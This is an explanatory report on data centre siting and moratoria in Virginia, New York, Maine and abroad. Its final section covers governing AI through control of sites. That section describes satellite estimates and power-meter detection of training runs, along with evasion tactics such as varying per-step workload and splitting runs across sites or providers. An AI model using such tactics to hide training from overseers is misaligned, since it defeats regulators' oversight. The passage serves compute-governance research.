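By 2026 Prince William's board had become far more cautious. In July it voted 8–0 against a plan for 2,000 acres of data centres in the Dulles South area, as Kraft reported in *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*. Members said they wanted to avoid "piecemeal development", and supervisor Tom Gordy praised the board for following its comprehensive plan.

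The county also changed its Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District, where data centres were a by-right use. Prince William County's *Res. No. 26-374* (2026) notes that the board had created the district in May 2016 and had last revised its development standards in 2019.

The board started work on the change on 3 March 2026 but told staff to stop on 19 May, which postponed a hearing planned for June, according to the county's timeline in *Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District (DCOZOD)*. On 9 June it restarted the work with a new resolution and made it staff's highest priority. The board voted unanimously on 22 September to end automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

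More than six months passed between the first vote and the last, which gave residents and companies time to comment but also gave developers time to secure their rights under the old rules. Venable's *Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development* (2026) warned developers that the chance to secure those rights would "close quickly" and lobbied to protect site plans filed before the change took effect. Loudoun reduced such a rush in 2025 by setting its cut-off date before the vote.

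### The Golden Substation and the Vantage turbines

Once a board has approved a data centre, several other bodies decide how and when it gets its power.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the land may hold a data centre | County board, or staff for a by-right use |
| Whether a substation may go on a site in Loudoun | County board |
| Whether a high-voltage line is needed, and its route | SCC |
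| When the site receives grid power | Dominion, with PJM checking the wider grid |
| How much on-site turbines may pollute | Virginia DEQ |

This division caused trouble in Sterling. Dominion could not supply power to Vantage's campus there until 2040, so Vantage ran the data centre on gas turbines day and night. Residents complained for months about fumes and a constant high-pitched noise. Dominion also wanted permission for its Golden Substation nearby. The SCC had already approved overhead lines from Golden to another substation, Mars, but the county was challenging the lines in court and pressing Dominion to bury them.

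The board could not move the line or order Dominion to supply Vantage sooner, but Dominion needed the board's approval to build the substation. On 1 September the board voted 5–4 to postpone the decision until December, because Saines, who represents Sterling, wanted a better design. Dominion then agreed to supply Vantage in about two years, after which the turbines would go. The board brought the vote forward to 5 November and approved the substation 6–3, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026).

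Saines said the plan would relieve an "unbearable situation" 12 years early. Randall, Briskman and TeKrony voted no. Opponents doubted that anyone had properly documented the promised benefits and feared that approving the substation would weaken the county's case against the line. Both concerns are reasonable, because a line is easier to justify once the substation at its end has permission, and residents will get relief only if Dominion delivers the power on time.

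The board nevertheless got something for Sterling that no zoning rule could have required. Other customers may now wait longer for power if Dominion had no capacity to spare. If it did have capacity, it is unclear why it told Vantage to wait until 2040. The agreement also sets an awkward precedent, because a company whose turbines disturbed its neighbours will get grid power 12 years sooner than planned.

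Substations used to attract much less attention. At the meeting in March 2025 that ended by-right approval, Loudoun's board approved one for a local electric cooperative in a batch of routine items, with no votes against. Disputes have since spread to Fairfax County, which tightened its rules in December 2025. Fairfax County's *Board of Supervisors Approves Electrical Substation Zoning Amendment* (2025) describes larger setbacks, stronger screening and noise studies near homes, although substations remain a by-right use in industrial areas. Woolsey (2026) reports in *Edsall Road substation denied by Fairfax County Planning Commission* that on 3 December 2026 the commission rejected a Dominion substation on a former office campus in Lincolnia because the surrounding area had become largely residential.

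### Can a county refuse a project because the grid is full?

Two companies, Quantum Park LLC and Ox LLC, have sued Loudoun County for refusing two applications, one for a data centre and one for a substation. The companies are seeking $334 million, about a quarter of what the county expects to collect from data centres this year. Voltgrid News reports that the county cited the strained grid when it refused the applications. Local television news had covered the lawsuits by 4 December (Key, *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*, 2026).

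These suits concern individual refusals, so they will not necessarily test the pause. But they could settle whether a county may refuse a development because the grid is strained. A county can normally consider whether roads and other public services can cope with a new development, and electricity seems similar. However, Dominion has a duty to serve customers in its territory, and the SCC decides whether new lines are needed, so the companies can argue that the county has taken over a judgement that belongs to Dominion and the SCC. Refusing a substation because the grid is strained also makes sense only if the substation would add more demand than it relieves.

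If the companies win, boards will have to base refusals on matters closer to the site, such as noise, height and distance from homes. If Loudoun wins, other counties will have a much stronger way to refuse data centres without declaring a moratorium.

### What counties do well and badly

Local officials know details that a state agency would probably miss, such as which industrial district has houses along its edge and which road already floods. A special exception lets them act on this knowledge by requiring cooling equipment to go on the far side of a building, or by refusing a site that no condition could make tolerable. Under by-right approval, staff could apply only standards written in advance.

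Elected boards also give residents a way to refuse consent, or to withdraw it at the next election. Public pressure can work even without a vote. In October 2026 Amazon dropped its plan for data centres on a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, which residents and elected officials had been fighting (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). But the people who attend hearings are not always typical of the county. A household that benefits from a lower tax rate has less reason to attend than one that expects a substation behind its garden.

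A county board has little reason to consider costs and benefits outside its borders when it approves a data centre or refuses a substation that other places need. Loudoun collects the property tax from a new data centre, while customers across PJM's region pay higher capacity prices and households throughout Dominion's territory help to pay for new lines. No body in Virginia compares all the proposed sites and chooses those that would need the fewest new lines.

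Developers often ask county officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before revealing who will use a site or how much power it will need, and this secrecy weakens the case for local consent. Developers have a legitimate reason for it while buying land, because prices jump once owners learn that a technology company is the buyer. FOX 5 DC reported that a farm in Woodbridge worth about $2 million went on sale for $50 million. But residents cannot usefully comment on a project if they learn its size and power needs only shortly before the hearing. A reasonable compromise would allow secrecy during the land purchase and end it when the company files its application. The tenant's name could stay private for longer, since it matters less to neighbours than the site's noise and its use of water and electricity.

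The industry's most justified complaint is that the rules keep changing. Within three years, Prince William County approved 22 million square feet of data centres beside a battlefield and then unanimously refused to allow them on 2,000 acres elsewhere. In Loudoun, a developer who applied in January 2025 would have been protected by the exemption that March, then threatened with losing it in September 2026. A data centre takes years to plan, and lenders charge more when they cannot tell whether a permit will last. Companies also file early and secure rights to sites they may never use, which makes it harder for counties and utilities to know what will be built.

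Voters are entitled to change their minds, so counties cannot promise developers that the rules will never change. Counties can make changes less damaging by setting a clear cut-off date and honouring exemptions for a fixed period. An expiry date announced in March 2025 would have given owners of the 23 exempt projects a deadline to build and let their neighbours know when the old rules would end.

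## Do moratoria and national siting rules stop construction or move it?

Moratoria usually stop some construction and move some, depending on whether a data centre would work just as well somewhere else. Projects that already have permits or grid contracts normally go ahead. Electricity use by Dublin's data centres kept rising for years after the grid there stopped accepting new ones. When Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019, developers began building across the border in Malaysia. The American pauses of 2026 are too recent to judge, and the only statewide one is in New York, a small market. The federal government wants faster construction, but it controls neither county zoning nor the supply of transformers and turbines.

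### New York's bill and the governor's order

On 4 June 2026 New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The bill would bar the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for one year from issuing permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Projects already under construction would be exempt (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*).

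The sponsors first proposed a three-year pause. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a public policy research centre in Albany, reports that the environmental study the bill requires is due no sooner than 18 months after the bill becomes law. The shorter pause would therefore end at least six months before the study meant to guide the state's new rules.

Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill but issued an executive order on 14 July, which made New York the first state with a statewide pause. The order stops the environmental department from deciding applications to build or expand large data centres, with a threshold of 50 MW, until another agency finishes an impact study. Hochul said this would take up to a year, but the order has no fixed end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

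The exemptions are broad. Applications the department judged complete before 14 July can proceed, as can sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The order does not affect local permits or routine state registrations, so a project that needs only these can still go ahead. The order counts all facilities on adjoining land together, which stops a developer from dividing one campus into several small applications. But a developer can still build a smaller campus, and Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) advises clients to consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 MW.

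The Rockefeller Institute describes five recent proposals in New York, which range from 180 MW in Albany to 635 MW in Massena and total 1,615 MW. All five exceed both thresholds. The whole New York–New Jersey market had 657 MW operating at the end of 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. The order could therefore prevent a lot of growth in New York while hardly affecting the national total.

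Even in New York, it will be hard to tell what stopped a particular project. A 300 MW proposal in Tonawanda was on hold before the order because the grid operator had a backlog. Lysander, the site of another 300 MW proposal, had adopted its own six-month moratorium in May.

Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was still on its way to the governor on 2 December. The law firm Hodgson Russ predicted in its summary, *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, that she would veto it by the end of the year. If she signed it instead, the lower threshold could apply to projects that developers had redesigned to stay just under 50 MW.

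### Maine, Maryland and the rest of the wave

Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York's. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027 while a new council studied their effects on electricity rates and the grid. It had no exemption for existing proposals, including one at a former paper mill in Jay, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026).

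Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted the Jay project, which she expected to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones and to reuse the mill's buildings and electrical equipment (Office of Governor Janet Mills, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). The House then voted 72–65 to override her, 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Mills still set up the council by executive order to carry out the study, but the pause did not take effect.

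Maryland's counties have acted separately, using powers that Virginia's counties lack. One adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026. A statewide bill, HB 120, would have banned construction and permits for data centres of any size, but it had not passed by June.

By the middle of 2026, legislators in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by the North Dakota Legislature. The power thresholds ranged from 1 MW in an earlier Virginia bill to 100 MW in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin. A 1 MW threshold would cover an ordinary company's computer building, but many large cloud buildings fall below 100 MW.

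Cities and counties have been much more willing than states to adopt pauses. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that most states have at least one locality that has moved to stop new construction, usually while officials write standards. By August, Texas had halted new data centre connections to its grid until the grid operator, ERCOT, completed an audit, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). That matters for whether construction moves elsewhere, because Texas is one of the main places a developer would otherwise go.

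### The statewide bills in Virginia

In October 2026 Virginia legislators filed several bills to halt data centre development across the state. The General Assembly will consider them in January. Senate Bill 843, from Russet Perry of Loudoun and Danica Roem of Prince William, would stop approvals from July 2027 to July 2030. The pause is meant to allow time to plan for the effects on the grid, transmission and customers' bills, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026).

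The bill would reach much further than Loudoun's pause, which is open to challenge because Virginia limits county powers. It covers site plans as well as rezonings and special permits, according to *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* (Scott, 2026), and so could stop projects that county staff must otherwise approve. *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026) reports that the bill would also bar state agencies from issuing approvals and halt on-site power plants and distribution lines that serve only data centres. A developer therefore could not avoid the pause by installing its own gas turbines.

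| Measure | Size covered | Length | Main exemptions | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bill | 20 MW or more | One year | Projects under construction | Awaiting the governor |
| New York's executive order | 50 MW or more | Until the impact study is finished | Completed applications; manufacturing, research, education and medical sites | In force |
| Maine's LD 307 | 20 MW or more | To November 2027 | None for existing proposals | Vetoed |
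| Virginia's SB 843 | All data centres | July 2027 to July 2030 | Approvals issued before the start date | To be debated in January |

The pause would start more than eight months after the bill's publication, which gives developers time to secure approvals first. Such periods proved valuable to applicants in both Loudoun and Prince William. Electricity use would also keep rising during the pause, because Dominion has already signed agreements for about three times the data centre demand it served at its 2025 peak. Some of those projects may still need permits, but the others could keep opening and filling up until 2030.

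### Fewer bills offering incentives

State legislators have become much less interested in attracting data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) compared two collections of state and federal bills. About 98 of the 308 bills in the first collection (32 per cent) would have created or increased incentives. In the second, from the 2026 legislatures, about 54 of 473 (11 per cent) would have. Nearly 90 per cent of the newer bills were meant to limit or investigate the problems data centres cause.

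Bernard tracks these bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, and may therefore look harder for restrictive ones. That would lower the percentage of bills that offer incentives, but it could not explain why the number of incentive bills fell from 98 to 54. Those two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first collection covered several years and the second a single round of legislative sessions. Many states also already had incentives, so they had less reason to propose new ones.

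The laws that states passed support Bernard's conclusion. Of 47 measures adopted by the end of July 2026, 16 imposed new regulations and nine cut existing incentives. Only two increased incentives, both in April 2025. But ending a tax break does not stop anyone from building, and most of Virginia's data centres would probably have been built there without one.

### The federal push to build faster

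The federal government has instead encouraged construction. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large AI data centres, including those that need more than 100 MW of new power, and for the power plants and lines that serve them. It told agencies to identify work that could skip a detailed environmental review and to make federal land available. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites for development, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. In January 2025 Joe Biden had also ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres.

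Faster federal permitting helps only when a federal permit is holding up the project. A federal agency may have to approve construction that fills wetlands, for example, but a typical data centre on private land in Virginia waits mainly for county approval and for Dominion to supply power. Building on federal land can get around some local opposition, because county zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own property. A private company that leases the land may be less protected from zoning. It still needs electricity, and customers well outside the site can end up paying for new power plants.

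The administration has been more cautious about overriding local decisions on data centres than state laws on AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to draft a national law that would replace many state AI rules, but told them not to propose replacing state laws on data centre infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. The Energy Department also tried to standardise grid connections nationally, which led FERC to issue separate orders to each grid operator.

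Congress had passed none of the 43 data centre bills introduced by the end of July 2026, and only 14 proposed new regulations. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a nationwide moratorium. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat like Ocasio-Cortez, replied that this would surrender AI to China (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). A national moratorium would prevent construction from moving to another state, but would make it more likely to move abroad.

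### Singapore: a pause, then a competition

Singapore is the clearest example of capacity crossing a border. In 2019 its government stopped approving new data centres because they used a lot of scarce land and electricity. By 2020 data centres used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity. Existing sites kept running, and projects approved earlier could still open.

Singapore ended its pause on new data centres in 2022, but replaced open applications with a competition for a small amount of new capacity. Companies had to show that their buildings would be efficient and would benefit the economy. In 2023 the government awarded about 80 MW to four bidders: Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. In 2024 it said it would allow at least another 300 MW, and it opened a second competition in December 2025.

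Meanwhile, developers built in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had only about 10 MW of data centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 the total was more than 1,000 MW, including projects under construction or planned. Fibre links kept the delay to Singapore very short, and land and power were cheaper. In Singapore, almost no data centre space was vacant by 2023, and rents were among the highest in Asia. The scarcity raised the value of existing data centres, so their owners benefited from the restriction.

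The pause does not explain all of Johor's growth. Much of it came after 2022, when Singapore had resumed approvals and the AI boom was raising demand everywhere. Singapore is also too small to have housed all the data centres built in Johor. It seems likely that the pause helped establish Johor as an alternative, and that lower costs and AI then made it much larger.

Data centres built in Johor instead of Singapore still caused emissions and used local water and power. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from natural gas, while peninsular Malaysia also burns a lot of coal. Johor soon faced its own concerns about water and power, and in 2024 a new state committee rejected nearly a third of the data centre applications it reviewed.

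### Dublin: the grid closes to newcomers

Ireland restricted grid connections rather than planning permission. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid companies to judge data centre requests by whether the local network was already strained and whether the site could generate its own power or cut its demand. Around Dublin this amounted to a halt on new connections, which the grid operator expected to last until about 2028.

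Data centres' electricity use still grew, from 14 per cent of Ireland's metered total in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, because sites with earlier contracts kept opening and adding servers. Ireland is the closest foreign parallel to Virginia, where signed agreements also far exceed current demand. A pause by a county or state is therefore unlikely to relieve the grid within a year or two.

Some developers in Ireland looked to gas plants on their own sites, and others expanded in other European countries. It is hard to say how many did so because of the restriction. Vacancy fell and rents rose in most of Europe's main data centre markets over the same period, so Dublin's rents alone do not show the restriction's effect.

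In December 2025 the regulator replaced the near-halt with a new connection policy. New data centres must provide power plants or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their demand. They must also meet 80 per cent of their annual use from additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, after a transition of up to six years. The policy is stricter than anything PJM has been able to impose. The requirement to provide power plants or storage protects other customers from a shortage of power plants, but many developers will probably choose gas plants, which may run for long periods.

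### The Netherlands: fewer places for the largest sites

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres in July 2019. A year later they resumed approvals, but only in chosen areas and with limits on power use. Officials used the pause to write a plan, which they finished roughly on schedule.

The national government intervened in February 2022, after a public dispute over a huge data centre that Meta planned on farmland in Zeewolde. For nine months it barred new sites that both covered more than 10 hectares and needed at least 70 MW, except in two northern areas that already had such sites. It later made the restriction permanent. Meta dropped its project in 2022.

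This rule steered the largest sites to the two northern areas within the country and did not restrict smaller ones. It could work as a siting policy because those areas had land, power and existing data centres. But Dutch grid shortages became severe in the same years and would have slowed construction even without the rules. Nobody can therefore say confidently how much of Amsterdam's fall in the world rankings came from the rules and how much from the lack of power. The effect on prices is also unclear, as in Dublin, because rents were rising across Europe.

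### China: moving the work on purpose

China has deliberately tried to move data centre construction. In 2022 it began a programme called "East Data, West Computing", which set up eight national computing hubs. Some are near the big eastern cities and handle work that needs a fast reply. Others are in western and northern regions such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou, which have more land and cheaper energy and can take on storage, backups and AI training.

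The programme helped bring very large sites to places that had few customers of their own, including the one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. But Beijing remained China's biggest data centre market. Cloud services still needed to be near their users and one another, as they do in Ashburn.

Despite cheap land and official support, many of China's new AI centres stood largely idle by 2025, and the price of renting computing power had fallen. Local governments had encouraged more construction than customers wanted, and some centres had chips or networks unsuited to large AI models. Any government that steers construction to particular places risks the same mistake, although a private company spending its own money has more reason to check for demand first.

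### What anyone can measure about displacement

A pause has moved a data centre if a company dropped one site because of the pause and built the same capacity at another site, where it would not otherwise have built it. This is hard for researchers to show because companies seldom reveal why they chose a site, and some apply in several places for a single project. If a developer applies in New York and Ohio and then builds in Ohio, it may have done so because of a pause in New York or because it already preferred Ohio.

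Totals for blocked and delayed projects don't show whether restrictions stop construction or move it, because those projects didn't necessarily move elsewhere. McGuireWoods writes that local bans and restrictions have blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. Most of that total was delayed rather than blocked. The estimate comes from Data Center Watch, which had already published it in 2025, so it doesn't cover the wave of restrictions in 2026.

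New York's grid queue is similarly hard to interpret. It held nearly 12 GW of data centre requests in May 2026, and Hochul's order may discourage many of them. But requests to AEP Ohio fell by more than half once it began charging for reserved power. If New York's queue has as large a share of projects that were unlikely to be built, several gigawatts of requests could disappear without any construction moving to another state.

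None of the foreign cases was a controlled experiment, but they suggest that capacity moves most easily when a cheaper place is close by, as in Johor, or when the work does not depend on location, as with AI training in Inner Mongolia. Cloud companies tied to an existing region tended to stay and pay more for space. A long pause in Loudoun would therefore probably raise rents in a market with almost no vacancy and push some cloud buildings into neighbouring counties. The same pause in rural Virginia would be more likely to send AI training campuses to Ohio or Texas.

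Displacement can defeat the purpose of a pause or serve it, depending on what the purpose was. A noisy building that moves from beside a housing estate to an industrial area has done what the neighbours wanted. A campus that moves from Virginia to Ohio relieves Virginia's transmission lines but still raises capacity prices across PJM. For carbon emissions, the share that moves matters as much as the grid it moves to. Suppose a 100 MW site would cause emissions of 0.2 tonnes per MWh in the state with the pause and 0.4 in the state that receives it. Stopping the site saves

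876,000 MWh × 0.2 = 175,200 tonnes a year,

while moving it produces 350,400 tonnes elsewhere. If half of the paused capacity moved to the dirtier grid, total emissions would be the same as before. If more than half moved, they would rise.

### The argument over pausing

Supporters want governments to set rules before the buildings arrive. The New York League of Conservation Voters argues in *Getting Data Centers Right* that the state can now set clear expectations "rather than reacting project by project". Early rules matter because approvals are hard to reverse. A developer may gain a vested right to build under the old rules, and its utility may already be building lines for it.

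A pause can also improve a government's bargaining position. Hochul's order directs agencies to draw up a framework for developers' payments to local communities, and to consider charging data centres upfront for grid improvements. Davis Polk advises clients to expect more demands of this kind. Singapore went further and made companies bid against one another for permission, which it could do because they badly wanted to be there. Maine had only nine data centres when Mills vetoed its pause, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, so developers could more easily have gone elsewhere. Loudoun's position is closer to Singapore's, at least for cloud companies.

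Opponents of moratoria point to the jobs and tax revenue that a place gives up. Mark McManus, president of a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Inside Climate News that a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". A place that adopts one does lose jobs, though some may reappear elsewhere. The loss would be especially large in Virginia, where most jobs linked to data centres are in construction. Loudoun would keep its revenue from existing buildings, but that revenue would grow more slowly.

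Uncertainty may cost developers more than a single delay. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Long and Webb that the industry's real worry is the precedent, because developers must now assume that any state could stop issuing permits. An open-ended order makes this worse, because lenders can plan around a known end date but not around a study that may run late.

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, argue for holding companies accountable rather than pausing construction. Virginia's experience strongly supports their position. A pause on new buildings would not reduce noise from existing ones, and it would not have stopped nearly 3,000 MW of existing data centres from disconnecting from the grid in July 2026. Rules on noise, ride-through and minimum payments can apply to existing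 buildings. Oversight also lets regulators approve good projects and refuse bad ones.

Rules can also target a specific harm. Scientific American reported that Southern Nevada's water authority backed a moratorium on evaporative cooling in new commercial and industrial buildings, which would still let companies build with other cooling systems. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, told the magazine that the real question is where to put data centres and how to limit the burden they place on others. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund argued for statewide standards in New York because projects may move to the town with the weakest rules if each locality sets its own.

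Even if one accepts the Brookings argument, the best reason for a pause is that oversight rules take time to write and developers can secure permits in the meantime. The Amsterdam example supports a short pause with a fixed end date and a specific set of rules to finish by then. A three-year statewide halt in Virginia is harder to justify on that basis, because regulators are already writing many of the rules it would wait for. Letting power plants and transmission lines catch up is a better argument for the halt, but a major line often takes five to seven years to build.

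## Can control over sites be used to govern AI itself?

Control over sites lets governments find large AI projects and delay them, but it gives them little say over what developers do with the computers. The largest training runs still need huge amounts of computing, which analysts can estimate from satellite images, though companies can spread a run over several sites. A bill in Congress would halt construction of AI data centres until the United States has AI safety laws, but it has not come to a vote. Some politicians who now support a national halt are mainly worried about electricity bills. Conditions tied to leases or power contracts could be more precise than a halt, provided someone can check what the chips are used for.

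### The argument for using sites

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest input to AI for governments to control. Anyone who has an algorithm or a dataset can copy it almost for free, but a chip has limited capacity and its owner can keep others from using it. Chips are also easy to count, and very few companies make the best ones. The paper argues that governments should act during training as well as afterwards, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it and copies of the model are hard to trace.

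Most of the policies they discuss work through chips and cloud companies. Extended to land and power, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers need very large computing sites to train the most capable models.
2. Such sites are few, easy to see and slow to build.
3. Governments control the land and much of the power.
4. Governments can therefore use sites to watch AI development, slow it down or set conditions on it.

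### Measuring a site from above

The claim that large sites are easy to see is well supported. Analysts at Epoch AI find them through news reports, permits and satellite images. Free, low-resolution images show when a developer clears the land. Sharper images, which Epoch AI buys, show the cooling equipment in enough detail to count the fans.

Because the chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates

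IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimates from these that the building has 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. With an overhead of 1.1 for heat from lights and power supplies, a figure chosen here for illustration, the computers could draw 191 MW. A permit gave the towers' water flow, which implies almost exactly the same cooling capacity. Permits for diesel generators are another useful check, because they often list the number and power of a site's generators.

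Epoch AI's estimates are usually right to within a factor of 1.4, which for the Omaha building means a range of 136 to 267 MW. That is accurate enough to tell a frontier training campus from an ordinary cloud building, but a regulator would still need an inspection to enforce a 200 MW limit.

Epoch AI made a larger error when it initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it covers a little under half of the world's AI computing, but the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. Sastry and colleagues add that a developer could hide a site underground or inside a factory, though nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer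 when they wrote.

The claim that sites are slow to build is weaker. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. A regulator who spots the cleared land has time to ask questions, but Congress could easily take longer to pass a law.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Satellite images show how much computing a site can do, but not what the computing is used for. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company uses a building, or how much of the building it uses. The same accelerators can train a model one week and answer prompts the next, and most data centres mix AI with other work. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments would need reports from the owners, which could expose customers' private information.

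A power meter might reveal some of this without relying on the owner's word. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of training in a site's power use. Power rises and falls as the chips calculate and then exchange results. The tempo drifts, so the method estimates how it most likely changed over time. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs at sites that claimed to be doing only inference, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

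The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding a training run, but only drastically varying the amount of work in each training step succeeded. In its strongest form, this hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more computation.

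The results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them on a working campus. The meter must also be on the site's own supply, so a government would need the operator's or the utility's cooperation. A rhythm in the power supply shows that training is under way, but not whether the model is dangerous.

### Do developers still need large sites?

If a government refuses permission for a giant campus, developers may build several smaller ones instead. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, next to gas plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. About 4,800 km of fibre would connect the sites. Each training step would take about 5 seconds and each exchange of results between sites about 0.22 seconds, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer than at a single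 site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

NVIDIA has already tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because long-distance links can fail and each site needs its own permits.

Spreading a training run across all 23 sites would not hide it, because each site would be visible from space, but it would defeat rules that judge each site separately. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a related tactic called compute structuring, in which a developer splits a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees the total. Detecting this would be difficult unless the providers shared information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that counting chips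 one data centre at a time is imprecise. A workable rule would have to add up all the compute a developer uses, wherever it is.

Training spread across thousands of computers on the ordinary internet would be much harder to police. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as the biggest frontier models. That computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that small groups could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training. It cites Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that controlling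 it would mean controlling all such networks.

Better algorithms weaken the lever in another way. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given result to a quarter each year. A model that needs a 1,000 MW site today would then need

1,000 MW ÷ 4³ = 16 MW

in three years, less than many ordinary cloud buildings use. Developers with the largest sites would benefit from the same algorithms and could train something better still. Site controls could therefore slow the leading developers for some years, but they are much less likely to keep a particular capability out of others' hands for long.

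### The bill to halt AI data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, describes the aim as slowing AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

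The bill would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres, including projects already under way. Existing sites could keep running. The halt would end only when Congress passed laws that

- require federal approval of AI products before release
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public
- ensure that new AI data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of nearby communities.

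A law on AI safety alone would therefore not be enough. The Energy Department could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. Its quarterly reports would cover water, noise, emissions and jobs. The bill does not require them to list the models a site trains, which is strange given that it cites warnings of human extinction.

Both versions went to committee, and no further action had been recorded by late August, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (LegiScan, 2026). The House bill had nine cosponsors at introduction, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). On 17 November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, a group of current and incoming members called for the bill to be passed, as *Some US House Dems urge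 a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reported. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, they will have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto it.

Other supporters of a national halt have different reasons. Representative Frank Pallone, who may lead the House energy committee next year, wants one until data centres no longer harm "our nation's air, water, and power bills" (Office of Rep. Frank Pallone, *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Siegel's *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (2026) reports that Pallone sees the threat of a halt as a way to win strict rules. Josh Hawley, the first Republican senator to call for a moratorium, would lift it once Congress guaranteed that electricity rates would not rise, according to VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. Congress could therefore impose a halt and later end it without passing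 any law on AI safety.

### Hospital servers and frontier training

Siting law is a blunt way to regulate AI because it applies to buildings, and similar buildings do very different work. Virginia's proposed three-year halt would treat a data centre that stores hospital records the same as one that trains a frontier model. The Data Center Coalition said a national halt would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

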